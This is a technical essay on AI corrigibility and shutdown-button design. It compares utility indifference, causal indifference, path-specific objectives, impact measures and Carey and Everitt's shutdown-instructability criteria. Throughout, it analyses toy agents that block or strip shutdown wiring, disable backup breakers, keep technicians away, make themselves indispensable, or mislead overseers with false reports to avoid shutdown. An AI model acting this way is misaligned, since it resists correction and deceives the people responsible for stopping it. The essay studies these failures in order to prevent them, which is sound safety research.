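Taylor interprets the interventions physically by imagining a roll of a three-sided die that the AI cannot see. With a very small probability ε, a hidden mechanism keeps the shutdown button from going down however hard anyone pushes. With the same probability, a mechanism pushes the button down by itself. Otherwise, the button works normally. The AI's utility function counts only the two rare outcomes, in which pushing or guarding the button has no effect, so the AI has no reason to do either.

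Such an AI would gather resources before the button can be pressed and put off important decisions until afterwards, because it doesn't yet know which of its two goals will count. In the terms of the previous section, the state of the button has value of information.

Taylor then describes two ways the design fails. One is that the AI makes bad bets, because it acts as if the state of the button had nothing to do with whether people want it pressed. Suppose the agent in the four-option example has chosen LEAVE, and somebody offers it a bet that applies only if no request comes. The agent wins 4 points if the run is harmful and loses 3 if it is harmless. When the agent imagines do(H=1), half of the runs are harmful, so the bet looks worth half a point. In reality, the human requests shutdown in every harmful case, so the bet applies only to harmless runs and the agent loses 3 points each time.

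Imposing the signal from outside cuts its connection with everything that normally causes it. This removes the advantage of ARRANGE, but it also causes the error, because some of those connections are real and useful to know about.

The other failure, which Taylor's post credits to Eliezer, arises because people may try to stop the AI by other means if the button doesn't work. Taylor's example is bombs. Half of the AI's objective covers worlds where the button stays up no matter who pushes it. In some of those worlds, people push the button, see nothing happen and use bombs, which would reduce the AI's normal utility. The AI therefore prefers policies that prevent this, for instance by manipulating people psychologically.

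A backup switch gives the four-option agent the same motive. Suppose the human can cut the power at a breaker if the agent keeps running when it shouldn't, and the agent can disable the breaker, which reduces its utility by 1. Under do(H=1), the human still wants to stop half of the runs and uses the breaker to do so, so LEAVE is worth 5. Disabling the breaker is worth 9. Neither option incurs the penalty k, because both leave the main wiring intact. These are the plain maximiser's scores for LEAVE and BLOCK, and CHARM, now worth 8.25, is no longer the best choice. The agent therefore disables the breaker, which its objective doesn't cover, but keeps the main wiring intact to avoid the penalty.

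One could tell people not to use other means when the button fails, but Taylor calls this brittle and unrealistic. It would also take away their last defence when they most need one. According to Taylor, both failures happen because an AI that ignores almost all of the actual probability ends up with strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. A form of indifference without causal counterfactuals might avoid this, but Taylor was unsure whether one exists.

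### Where the intervention is made

Causal indifference protects only what lies downstream of the intervention. Setting H to 0 tests whether a request would stop the agent, but not whether a human who wants to make a request can do so. The agent in the table rejects BLOCK because blocking lowers its score by a point. If blocking added a point instead, BLOCK would score 11 and tie with CHARM, no matter how large the penalty k was.

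*Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes an AI that treats the state of the button as something no action can alter. The AI will give up a little utility to find out whether somebody has pressed the button, or to fix a circuit breaker that carries the signal. But it ignores a human hand moving towards the button, and it may press the button by accident if the button is in its way.

A designer could apply the intervention to the human's wish to press the button instead of to the button itself. The button and the route to it would then lie downstream of the intervention, where the agent might have a reason to keep them working. *Stop button: towards a causal solution* contains an objection to a design of this kind. In the objection's example, an AI locks every door leading to its button and puts heavy shielding around it. People want to press the button for ordinary reasons, but the AI cares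 only about a wish that an intervention has produced. If the AI can tell the two kinds of wish apart, it can keep the channel open for imagined people whose wish comes from the intervention and close it to real people.

The agent in the table cannot distinguish between imposed and ordinary requests, because both use the same wiring. This suggests that any design based on imagined signals must prevent the agent from building a channel that works only for the signals its objective counts.

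### Designs that reward preservation directly

Designers can also make the state of the switch a goal in itself, instead of deriving its protection from an imagined request. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this with five utility terms. In descending order of weight, they reward the agent for waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact on the world and doing its task. Nayebi chooses the weights so that the safety terms outweigh the task.

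The term for the switch is

$$U_2 = -\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{b}[W] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}[W]\,\right|,$$

where b is the agent's belief about the world before it moves, b′ is its prediction of the world afterwards, and W is 1 if waiting for the human and then receiving an "off" reply would shut the agent down. If the agent is sure that the switch works and sure that stripping it would break it, then stripping gives -1, the worst possible value. The agent doesn't have to imagine a request to see the loss, and no compensation cancels it.

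Nayebi proves that an optimal agent with these terms is corrigible in a single-round game. The theorem would hold without the switch term, $U_2$, so it isn't evidence that the term works. The agent always waits for approval because waiting has the largest weight, and Nayebi assumes that waiting never disables the switch. $U_2$ is therefore 0 whatever its weight.

The term could matter after the human approves something. Suppose the agent proposes to salvage some parts, and the human agrees without realising that the shutdown wiring needs them. The agent has waited for approval without necessarily lying. $U_2$ still penalises the proposal because the prediction b′ includes the human's reply and its consequences. With Nayebi's weights, the penalty for completely losing a working switch outweighs any gain on the task. But the conditions on the weights do not determine how large the penalty for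 a slight loss of reliability must be. A proposal that makes the switch 0.4 percentage points less reliable loses only 0.004 of the weight on $U_2$, and a large enough gain on the task might outweigh that. The same difficulty arises with k. Designers could reduce it by also including the switch in the low-impact term, for which Nayebi does require a weight large enough to make the smallest possible penalty count.

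For games with many rounds, Nayebi adds rules against disabling or hiding the switch and against creating subagents that break the rules. The guarantee for subagents assumes that each one inherits the same five values. Without this assumption, somebody would have to check every subagent, and Nayebi proves that no algorithm can determine, for all agents and environments, whether an agent will ever break the rules. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program eventually stops), which is known to be impossible. Checking only a fixed number of steps is feasible. A causally indifferent agent would face the same obstacle in determining W for a subagent whose code came from elsewhere, and would have to estimate it.

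An agent can also come to protect its shutdown mechanism without a separate utility term for doing so. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, adds a safety layer to a utility maximiser and reports that the agents have an emergent incentive to protect its key elements. The proofs cover a large set of non-hostile environments. In a hostile environment, outside forces may be strong enough to break the safety features regardless of the agent's incentives, and Holtman leaves open how an agent should degrade gracefully after a successful attack.

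A more recent design starts from the idea behind utility indifference. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) converts nearly any goal into one that accepts updates, using predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent updates at no cost. These predictions alone assign no value to a working update channel because they describe a situation in which the channel isn't used, so any protection for the channel must come from a separate rule.

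### Valuing the channel too much

If k is high enough that no foreseeable gain would lead the agent to damage the channel, the agent may sacrifice too much of its task to protect it. Suppose a spare relay would lower the chance of a failed shutdown by 0.1 percentage points and use up 5 of the 10 points the agent can earn from its task. With k at 20, the relay is worth only 0.02 points to the agent, so the agent doesn't install it. With k at 10,000, the relay is worth 10 points, so the agent installs it and then looks for further improvements. A low k permits gradual damage, a high k encourages the kind of waste that Soares and colleagues warned about, and the right value depends on the task.

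Nayebi's term, $U_2$, avoids wasted effort on an already reliable switch because it penalises changes in reliability in either direction. An agent gets 0 for leaving the switch alone and less than 0 for making it more reliable. But this also discourages repairs. If the switch has a 50% chance of working and the agent could restore it fully, the repair would give $U_2$ a value of -0.5, while doing nothing would give 0. That conflicts with the informal criterion that a corrigible agent should tend to repair its safety measures. Penalising only reductions in reliability would make repairs neutral, so the agent would make them only if another term favoured doing so.

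It isn't obvious that an agent should be eager to repair its shutdown channel. Arbital's article on corrigibility describes a stronger form in which the AI would rebuild its shutdown button if somebody destroyed it. The article leaves this out of the main specification because people might prefer an AI that is passive about its shutdown to one that tries to help with it.

The incentive to preserve the shutdown channel could cause conflict during maintenance. Suppose a technician wants to disconnect the shutdown wiring during a run to replace it. With k at 20, the causally indifferent agent's score falls by 20 while the wiring is out, because an imagined shutdown request would fail. The agent therefore gains by keeping the technician away if doing so lowers its score by less than 20. An agent that guards its off-switch against the people responsible for it is resisting correction, and the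 off-switch was supposed to make such resistance harmless. The overseers can avoid this particular conflict by shutting the agent down before they start work. This is harder if they plan to move to a different shutdown mechanism that the agent considers less reliable, because the agent has a reason to oppose the plan as soon as it learns of it.

A strong preservation incentive also makes the definition of shutdown more important. Carey and Everitt note that abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that shutdown should ideally include a responsible return of control to the user. The penalty -k depends only on whether the agent and its subagents have stopped. If the penalty is large, the agent would prefer a switch that cuts everything at once to an orderly handover with a slightly higher chance of failing, even if the sudden stop leaves a city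 without power.

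## Removing the control incentive and the side effects that remain

Under both forms of indifference, the agent evaluates its first decision using an imagined shutdown signal that the decision cannot affect. Designers can apply the same technique to any variable they don't want an agent to exploit, such as a user's political opinions or a share price. This removes the agent's reason to control the variable, but the agent may still change it while pursuing something else.

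### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of an agent's environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. The preferences of people who use a recommendation system are an example. Designers would struggle to write down which preferences people ought to have, and a system that earns clicks by predicting people's tastes can earn more by making those tastes more predictable. Sometimes designers know what reward they want but cannot enforce it, because the delicate part is the mechanism that computes the reward.

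Farquhar and colleagues leave the reward as it is and change how the agent compares its options:

1. The designers divide the environment into delicate variables, Z, and robust variables, which they are content for the agent to influence.
2. They choose a baseline decision, $\bar{d}$, and work out what values Z would have after it.
3. The agent scores each decision d by the utility that would result if Z had those baseline values and everything else responded to d.
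4. The agent makes the decision with the highest expected score.

For any setting ε of the random inputs, the score is the nested counterfactual

$$U_{d,\,Z_{\bar{d}}}(\varepsilon).$$

This is a *path-specific objective*, because it counts a decision's effects along some causal paths but not through Z. In the diagram of the objective, no path leads from the decision to Z, so the graphical criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on Z whatever the functions are. Such a path still exists in the real environment, but the objective doesn't count the effects the agent has through it.

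Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the baseline values. The most principled is to simulate how Z would develop under a trusted policy. Designers who can't simulate this can use a rule for how Z normally changes or freeze Z at its present value. Whichever they use, the baseline must not depend on the agent's actual decision, even indirectly, or the control incentive returns.

Several earlier proposals are path-specific objectives with different baselines. One rewards a recommendation system according to a frozen model of the user's preferences. Another has an agent evaluate future plans by its present reward function, so it gains nothing by tampering with that function. Taylor also proposed maximising a quantity while ignoring effects through one channel, mostly for agents that make a single decision.

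### Two experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the idea on an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. The person's position is the delicate variable, and the baseline is wherever the person is now. The path-specific agent therefore evaluates the short path as if the person would still be blocking it after a push. To measure the harm, the experimenters calculated a corrected return, hidden from the agents, that subtracts 11 for pushing.

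| Agent | Behaviour | Return | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maximiser | Pushes the person, takes the short path | 10 | -1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long path | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent with random actions sometimes pushes the person by accident. Once the person is in the river, the short path is open and the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what designers want, since the agent adapts to changes without deliberately causing them. This behavior is less welcome if the delicate variable is a shutdown signal. An agent that had accidentally kept a human from asking for shutdown would carry on and take advantage of not having been asked to stop.

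For a more complex test, Farquhar and colleagues used Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's simulation of content recommendation, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks choose the articles and get a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click come back more often, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. They changed the score used to select networks so that it counted the clicks users would have made with baseline preferences.

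Over 100 runs, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training. The networks lost little accuracy, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. A rival method, which moves each network to a different group of users at every step, also reduced drift at first. But it eventually made the networks more accurate, and preferences then drifted further.

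None of the baselines stopped the drift in users' preferences. Even a network that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users in this simulation grow to like whatever they see. An accurate network shows the same topics more often than a random one, so it changes preferences faster even if it has no incentive to change them.

Removing a control incentive therefore protects a variable only if the variable is *stable*, which Farquhar and colleagues define as robust against unmotivated influence. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. A single example can show that a variable is unstable, but nobody has a general method for proving stability.

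### The shutdown signal as the delicate variable

Carey and Everitt describe causal indifference as a path-specific objective that blocks the path from D1 to H. In this objective, H is the delicate variable, with both 0 and 1 as baseline values. Utility indifference roughly fits the same pattern, with a baseline of 1.

Another option is a policy baseline, where the agent's reward depends on the signal it would have received in the same case if it had chosen LEAVE. Suppose the agent gets the normal reward when that signal is 1 and the shutdown reward when it is 0, with a penalty of 20 for failing to stop.

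| Option at D1 | Score with the signal fixed at 1 | Score with the signal that LEAVE would have produced |
|---|---|---|
| LEAVE | 10 | 5 |
| BLOCK | 9 | 4.5 |
| STRIP | 12 | -4 |
| CHARM | 11 | 5.5 |

With LEAVE's signal, the agent protects the wiring, as a causally indifferent agent does. This baseline also preserves the connection between requests and their causes. An agent that evaluates its actions under do(H=1) accepts the bet that wins on harmful runs and loses on harmless ones, even though the bet applies only if no request comes. With LEAVE's signal, the agent rejects the bet because it applies only to harmless runs. The agent also gains nothing from ARRANGE, because the substituted signal is the one that WATCH would have produced.

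The agent still chooses CHARM, which scores half a point more than LEAVE. The misleading reports add a point in every run that continues, and the objective does not include their effect on the real signal.

Designers also have to be careful about which variables they treat as delicate. If they included the wiring, W, to remove the agent's reason to interfere with it, the agent would score STRIP as if the wiring still worked. STRIP would be worth 12 in half of cases and 0 in the other half, an average of 6, which beats CHARM, so the agent would take the wiring apart.

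### Planning in one world and acting in another

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds safety mechanisms on a related idea. A machine learning system constructs a model of a world that deliberately differs from the real one. The agent finds the action that maximises expected utility in this planning world, then performs the same action in the real world. Holtman represents the method with two diagrams, one for the agent's planning model and one for the world its actions affect. He uses the method to design an emergency stop button and a safety interlock that would stop an agent before it could enter an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of self-improvement.

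In a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a 2021 post by Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, Holtman compared his design with the one by Carey and colleagues. In both designs, utility depends on a node that records something from the past, such as a user's original opinions, so the agent has no incentive to control later versions of that node. Carey and colleagues studied agents that take a single action, and Holtman extended the construction to agents that take many.

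He illustrated the benefit with a system that suggests five posts in a row. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability only 0.4, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on all later panda posts. Five panda posts therefore get an average of 2 clicks, and five cat posts get just under 1. If the system's objective is calculated as if the user's opinions stayed the same, the average for panda posts is only about 0.66, so the system suggests cat posts.

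Holtman acknowledged that if every available post changes people's opinions, the system will change them whichever one it chooses, even without a control incentive. His diagram still has an arrow from the agent's decision to the user's later opinions, and he called that arrow a clear warning that the agent may influence them as a side effect.

In the four-option example, the agent's behavior depends heavily on the choice of planning world. If no shutdown request comes in the planning world, the agent strips the real wiring, just as a utility-indifferent agent does. A separate mechanism, such as the safety layer in Holtman's 2019 agents, would then have to protect the wiring.

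### Impact incentives

Carey defines an *impact incentive* to cover effects that an agent has on a variable for any reason. The definition compares an optimal policy with a baseline policy, π′. Let δ measure the distance between two values of a variable W, and let c be a positive threshold. There is an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy π satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(W^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big)\big] > c$$

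for some setting ε of the random inputs. Since ε settles everything else, the expectation matters only if the policies themselves involve chance. The definition in the thesis restricts W to variables that are not downstream of the decision, which must be a slip, because no policy could shift such a variable.

A diagram with one decision admits an impact incentive on W if and only if W and some utility node are both downstream of the decision. If W is not downstream, it has the same value under every policy. If no utility node is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which leaves W unchanged. If both are downstream, one can let W and the utility each copy the decision. The agent must then choose 1 to maximize utility, which also sets W to 1.

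An instrumental control incentive requires a path from the decision through W to the utility. An impact incentive requires only a fork, with one path from the decision to W and another to the utility. A path-specific objective can remove the path through W and leave the fork in place.

CHARM is an example of this. Suppose that STRIP is unavailable, compensation is exact and the baseline is LEAVE. Let δ be 1 if the two signals differ and 0 if they match. CHARM is the agent's only optimal choice, and it changes the signal from 0 to 1 in half of the harmful cases, so the agent has an impact incentive on H for any threshold below 1. With exact compensation, the agent still has no control incentive on H.

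Similarly, in STRIP the utility-indifferent agent has an impact incentive on W but no control incentive, at least if one lets the compensation change with the wiring. The broken shutdown equipment and the misinformed overseer in the informal counterexamples are therefore both side effects of pursuing the normal reward.

An impact incentive doesn't show how serious an effect is. One setting of the random inputs is enough to establish the incentive, even if that setting occurs in one run in a million. The incentive also depends on the baseline policy, since an agent that always misleads the human has no impact relative to a baseline that does the same.

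### Manipulation for an unrelated reward

Carey and Everitt's toy model of a manipulated overseer is a counterexample to both forms of indifference. The agent's normal reward is 1 for carrying on, plus a bonus γ for manipulating the human. A manipulated human may not ask for a shutdown they want. The shutdown reward is 0 for stopping and -1 for carrying on.

Manipulating the human raises the value of the utility-indifferent agent's first decision from 1 to 1 + γ, so the agent does it however small γ is. The causally indifferent agent also manipulates the human. It counts its shutdown reward as well, but manipulation doesn't lower that reward because the agent can still stop when an imagined request arrives.

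The human fails to ask for shutdown only as a side effect, and neither agent manipulates the human in order to suppress the request. The bonus doesn't depend on what the human wants, so a request carries no information about the agent's rewards, which is the condition for exact compensation to remove the control incentive.

Carey and Everitt give the human's expected utility under the manipulating agent as -1/4, compared with 0 for shutdown, but the functions printed in Carey's thesis don't produce that figure. In the thesis, carrying on is worth -4 to a human who wants shutdown and -1 to one who does not. With the printed rule for the request, the human gets -1/2, but that rule doesn't match the description. A rule that does match it gives -3/2. The figure of -1/4 would be correct if carrying on were worth 3/2 to a human who wants it, and an agent that left the human alone would then give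 them 3/4. In all three versions, the manipulating agent is worse for the human than shutdown.

Carey and Everitt's own guarantees for indifference assume that the agent leaves the human willing and able to ask for shutdown whenever it is needed, and the example violates this assumption. Farquhar and colleagues would say that the signal has to be stable. They think stability is plausible for things that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. A button in a locked room might be stable enough. The judgement of the person who presses it is harder to isolate, because people usually decide whether to stop a system from its work and its reports. An agent that changes its reports for any reason can change that decision.

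### Penalising the impact

Designers can also penalize the side effect itself with an *impact measure*, which reduces the agent's utility in proportion to the distance between a variable and its baseline value. Suppose the compensated agent loses λ points whenever the signal differs from the one LEAVE would have produced. CHARM changes the signal in a quarter of cases, so its score falls to 11 - λ/4. If λ is above 4, the agent prefers LEAVE to CHARM. STRIP keeps its score of 12 because the human still makes the same requests, so designers would need to add a separate penalty for changing the wiring.

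Carey points out that this kind of penalty creates a new control incentive. Because the variable now affects the agent's utility, the agent will act to keep it near its baseline, which can work against the human. For example, if the human would normally overlook some harmful runs, an honest warning from the agent would raise the number of requests above the baseline, so the penalty would discourage the agent from warning the human.

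According to Carey, path-specific objectives are suitable when the worry is deliberate manipulation of a variable and some drift in it is acceptable. For example, users may discover new interests through a recommendation system without anything having gone wrong. Impact measures are suitable when designers know how the variable should behave and want to prevent any departure from that. The shutdown signal fits neither case well, because designers want people to ask for shutdown in the right cases, and neither letting the signal drift nor holding it at a baseline ensures this.

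The penalty also requires designers to know what signal LEAVE would have produced in each case. To avoid this, Carey suggests comparing only the variable's overall distributions under the two policies, which an experiment can measure. But an agent could then choose ARRANGE without penalty, because ARRANGE leaves the frequency of requests unchanged.

### Combinations that never occur

Armstrong and Gorman raised a different objection. They accepted that a path-specific objective removes the control incentive in theory, but asked what happens when an AI has to learn the objective from data.

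In their example, an AI chooses the first opponent for each new player of a mobile game and tries to maximise what the player spends. If a strong opponent wins with a flashy, expensive sword, the player credits the sword for the win and buys it, although a cheaper longsword is just as good. The designers treat the player's ranking of the weapons as delicate and replace it, in the AI's predictions, with the player's original ranking. The AI now predicts that the player will buy the longsword whichever opponent they face, so it no longer gains by choosing an opponent who shows off the expensive sword.

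Now suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. It is no more powerful than the longsword, but it has to be used differently, and players learn how by watching their opponent. In the AI's data, players who faced the mace both overrate it and know how to use it, while players who faced the longsword do neither. To calculate its objective, the AI has to predict what players would buy if they had learned to use the mace but still ranked the weapons as before, and its data contains no such players.

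The data fit equally well whether purchases follow the player's ranking or the player's skill. If they follow ranking, the AI predicts a longsword and the objective works as intended. If they follow skill, the AI predicts a mace and keeps promoting the mace exactly as before. Armstrong and Gorman expect this problem whenever the delicate variable and the other effects of a decision share information.

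A larger dataset might include a few people with the missing combination, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then base its treatment of every player on the artist's behaviour.

One of the researchers behind the criticised design agreed that an agent may still influence a variable that it has no incentive to control. The concept of a control incentive was meant to capture an agent's instrumental goals, and the researchers had recently added "instrumental" to its name to distinguish these goals from side effects. Armstrong thought the danger went further, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The researcher acknowledged that there might be subtleties here.

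Both sides can be right, because the diagram describes the objective the designers intended, whereas the AI maximises its own estimate of that objective. The AI has to estimate both the baseline value of the delicate variable and the utility of combining a decision with that value. If it is wrong about the baseline value, it may make poor decisions, but it still has no control incentive as long as its guess doesn't depend on its actions. If it is wrong about the utility, as in the example of the mace, it can again gain from manipulation.

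### Estimating the counterfactual for a shutdown signal

Designers can set a shutdown signal themselves, which they can't do with a person's opinions. In ordinary runs, no shutdown request ever arrives after BLOCK, so an agent that learns only from those runs never finds out what would happen if one did. Causal indifference needs that information. The designers can supply it by setting the signal at random during training, so that every first decision occurs with each signal in some runs.

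This works for objectives that fix the signal from outside, but not for the baseline that uses the signal LEAVE would have produced. To evaluate the bet on harmful runs, the agent has to know that the human would have stopped exactly those runs, and random signals break that connection. The designers could let some runs proceed normally, record which kinds of run the human stops, and combine these records with the rewards from the randomised runs. But this requires sorting the runs into harmful and harmless ones, and designers who could do that reliably would have much less need for the human's request.

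Farquhar and colleagues show, using an earlier theorem, that even unlimited experiments cannot in general determine path-specific effects beyond a single time step. Suppose the agent's first action affects the robust state, which then affects both the reward and the delicate state. A path-specific objective counts the influence on the reward but ignores the influence on the delicate state. Measuring this would require the robust state to have one value for the reward and another for the delicate state, but in any real run it has only one. The effects can be calculated in a simulator, where the designers know every function, or under extra assumptions that no experiment can confirm.

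Holtman points out that a practical recommendation system also needs a good model of each user's original opinions, which is hard to build from one person's clicks. Real systems pool the clicks of many users, which makes it difficult to separate opinions people held before seeing the posts from opinions they formed afterwards. Learning from only one post per user would avoid this but leave far less data. Carey is more hopeful and cites work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who infer hidden preferences from gradual shifts in behaviour over long interactions, under assumptions that Carey considers natural.

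Armstrong and Gorman suggest building the counterfactual on a random future event that is independent of everything the agent does now, as in Armstrong's original proposal. For shutdown, a chance device could occasionally set the signal regardless of what the human wants, and the agent's objective could count only those runs. Because those runs would actually happen, designers could measure their rewards. But a signal set by chance is no longer evidence of harm, so the agent would again accept the bet on harmful runs.

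## Judging indifferent agents by how they behave at shutdown

An agent that misleads its overseer to avoid shutdown may cause the human the same harm as one that does so for an unrelated reward. Carey and Everitt set a goal that both agents fail, because they define it by what an agent does and how the human fares, regardless of the agent's reasons.

### A definition without motives

Soares and colleagues described corrigibility partly in terms of intention, since a corrigible agent must not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive its programmers. They also stated their formal criteria as incentives. Carey and Everitt see the appeal of defining corrigibility by intention, but think that formalising this directly would probably require a formal theory of intent. They consider a behavioural definition easier to test, because a tester doesn't have to look inside the agent or assume that it maximises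 a utility function. The definitions of incentives do require that assumption, because they refer to what every optimal policy does.

Carey gives a further reason in the thesis. Graphical criteria can show whether an incentive may be present, but safety can depend on exactly how one variable responds to another. For example, an agent that always does the opposite of what the human asks has the same response incentive as an obedient one.

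The definition applies to an agent and a human together, so an agent may be safe with an overseer who reads its reports and unsafe with one who doesn't, even if it behaves the same way with both.

The result that matters is the human's expected utility. Carey and Everitt call a policy *beneficial* if

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \geq 0.$$

Zero stands for a neutral level, which designers can place wherever they like by adding a constant to U.

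### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions. Let $\mathrm{pa}^H$ be what the human knows when deciding whether to ask for shutdown, and let $U_{S=0}$ be the human's utility if something outside the model shut the agent down.

- Obedience: $P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$.
- Vigilance: with probability 1, if $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^H] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid \mathrm{pa}^H]$, then $H=0$.
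- Caution: $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

An agent is not obedient if it ignores a shutdown request, or if it is willing to stop but can't because the wiring is broken or its subagents keep running.

An obedient agent could still avoid shutdown by making sure that nobody requests it. Vigilance prevents this by requiring the human to request shutdown whenever, given what they know, it would be better than what the agent is going to do. The expected utilities in the formula depend on the agent's actual policy, not on the human's opinion of it, so a human who believes shutdown is unnecessary may fail to be vigilant. A vigilant human may also request shutdown when it isn't necessary.

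Caution addresses the case of an agent that makes itself indispensable. Suppose the agent in the four-option example takes charge of a cooling system that breaks down when the agent stops, and the human then loses 15. In a harmful run, the human loses only 10 if the agent carries on, so a vigilant human never asks for shutdown. The agent would obey if asked, but the human's expected utility is -3, because half of the runs are worth 4 and half are worth -10. The policy isn't cautious, since $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]$ is -15.

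### Why the three conditions are enough

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. The proof starts from some information $\mathrm{pa}^H$ that the human might have, and supposes that it makes the agent's conduct look worse than shutdown:

1. By supposition, $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^H] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid \mathrm{pa}^H]$.
2. By vigilance, the human asks for shutdown, so H=0.
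3. By obedience, the agent shuts down, so S=0. Obedience concerns a signal set from outside, but setting H to 0 changes nothing when H is already 0.
4. If the agent shuts down anyway, U and $U_{S=0}$ are the same, so the two expectations in step 1 are equal.

Step 4 contradicts step 1, so no such information can exist. Whatever the human knows, the agent's conduct is at least as good for them in expectation as shutdown. Averaging over everything the human might know gives

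$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] = \sum_{\mathrm{pa}^H} P^{\pi}(\mathrm{pa}^H)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^H] \geq \sum_{\mathrm{pa}^H} P^{\pi}(\mathrm{pa}^H)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid \mathrm{pa}^H] = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0.$$

Both sums use the same probabilities, because the human's information comes before the shutdown event and so can't depend on it. The last inequality is the caution condition. Carey and Everitt's version uses the same facts, but it adds up the cases in step 1 separately instead of showing that there are none.

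The proof doesn't use the agent's reward, so the guarantee holds however badly the designers specified that reward. The guarantee is also modest, because an agent that always shuts down satisfies it with an expected utility of 0, provided that shutting down does no harm.

Obedience fully covers three of the four requirements Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent: the agent goes along with shutdown, the shutdown signal results in shutdown, and any subagents stop too. It only partly covers the fourth, a ban on manipulation. Carey and Everitt point out that a shutdown instructable agent might cure cancer and also manipulate the human into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would still let it continue, because the cure outweighs the manipulation. The agent might even manipulate the human into being vigilant.

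### The four options

In the four-option example, shutdown is always worth 0 to the human, so all four options are cautious. A harmless run is worth 4 and a harmful one is worth -10, and each occurs half the time.

| Option at D1 | Obedient | Vigilant human | Human's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAVE | Yes | Yes | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| BLOCK | Yes | No | 0.5 × 4 - 0.5 × 10 = -3 |
| STRIP | No | Yes | 0.5 × 4 - 0.5 × 10 = -3 |
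| CHARM | Yes | No | 0.5 × 4 - 0.25 × 10 = -0.5 |

Only LEAVE is shutdown instructable. After BLOCK, the wiring still works, so the agent would stop if somebody set H to 0, but the human can't ask for shutdown in harmful runs. After STRIP, the human asks for shutdown in every harmful run, but the agent doesn't stop. Although BLOCK and STRIP are equally bad for the human, repairing BLOCK requires restoring the human's ability to ask, while repairing STRIP requires restoring the wiring.

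For CHARM, the verdict could depend on what the human knows. If they can see that a run is harmful and the reports talk them out of acting, every harmful run they let through is a lapse in vigilance. If the reports are all they have, a clean report still leaves a one-in-three chance of harm, since harmless runs make up 0.5 of all cases and concealed harmful ones 0.25. Continuing after a clean report is then worth

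$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 4 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 10 = -\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

A vigilant human would therefore ask for shutdown after every report, clean or not. CHARM fails either way.

If the misleading reports conceal 30% of the harmful runs instead of half, continuing after a clean report is worth about 0.77, so a human who has only the reports can let the agent continue and still be vigilant. The human's expected utility is 0.5, compared with 2 under LEAVE. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. That seems too strong, because their formula excludes deception only when it makes continuing worse than shutdown, given the information the human still has.

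### Obeying requests that never come

Carey and Everitt also define a weaker property. A policy is *obedient on distribution* if

$$P^{\pi}(S \neq 0,\ H=0) = 0,$$

which means that the agent never keeps running after a request that actually occurs. A policy that is obedient in this sense, ensures vigilance and is cautious is *weakly* shutdown instructable.

Suppose the wiring in the four-option example only delivers a message, and by D2 the agent can tell whether a run is harmful. It has chosen LEAVE, so requests come only in harmful runs. It stops if asked during a harmful run but would carry on if asked during a harmless one. It therefore obeys every request it receives. If somebody set H to 0 in every run, though, it would stop in only half of them, so it isn't obedient in the full sense.

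The human's expected utility is still 2. Step 3 of the proof uses obedience only where the human actually asks for shutdown, so the weaker property is enough to make a policy beneficial. The stronger property matters when the human starts asking in new situations.

### What each kind of indifference has to assume

Carey and Everitt prove one result about utility indifference (Proposition 16) and one about causal indifference (Proposition 17). In both, some value of k, which is again the penalty for failing to stop, makes the agent safe. In the table, a "possible first decision" is one that maximises $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1]$, the quantity a utility-indifferent agent maximises at D1.

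| | Utility indifference | Causal indifference | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Every possible first decision keeps the human vigilant | Every optimal policy does so once k is large enough | CHARM |
| Obedience | Every possible first decision leaves some way to obey | At least one policy is obedient | STRIP, subagents that won't stop |
| Requests | Both instructions have some chance of occurring under every policy | No condition | BLOCK |
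| Caution | Every policy is cautious | Every optimal policy is cautious once k is large enough | The indispensable agent |
| Conclusion | Weakly shutdown instructable | Shutdown instructable | |

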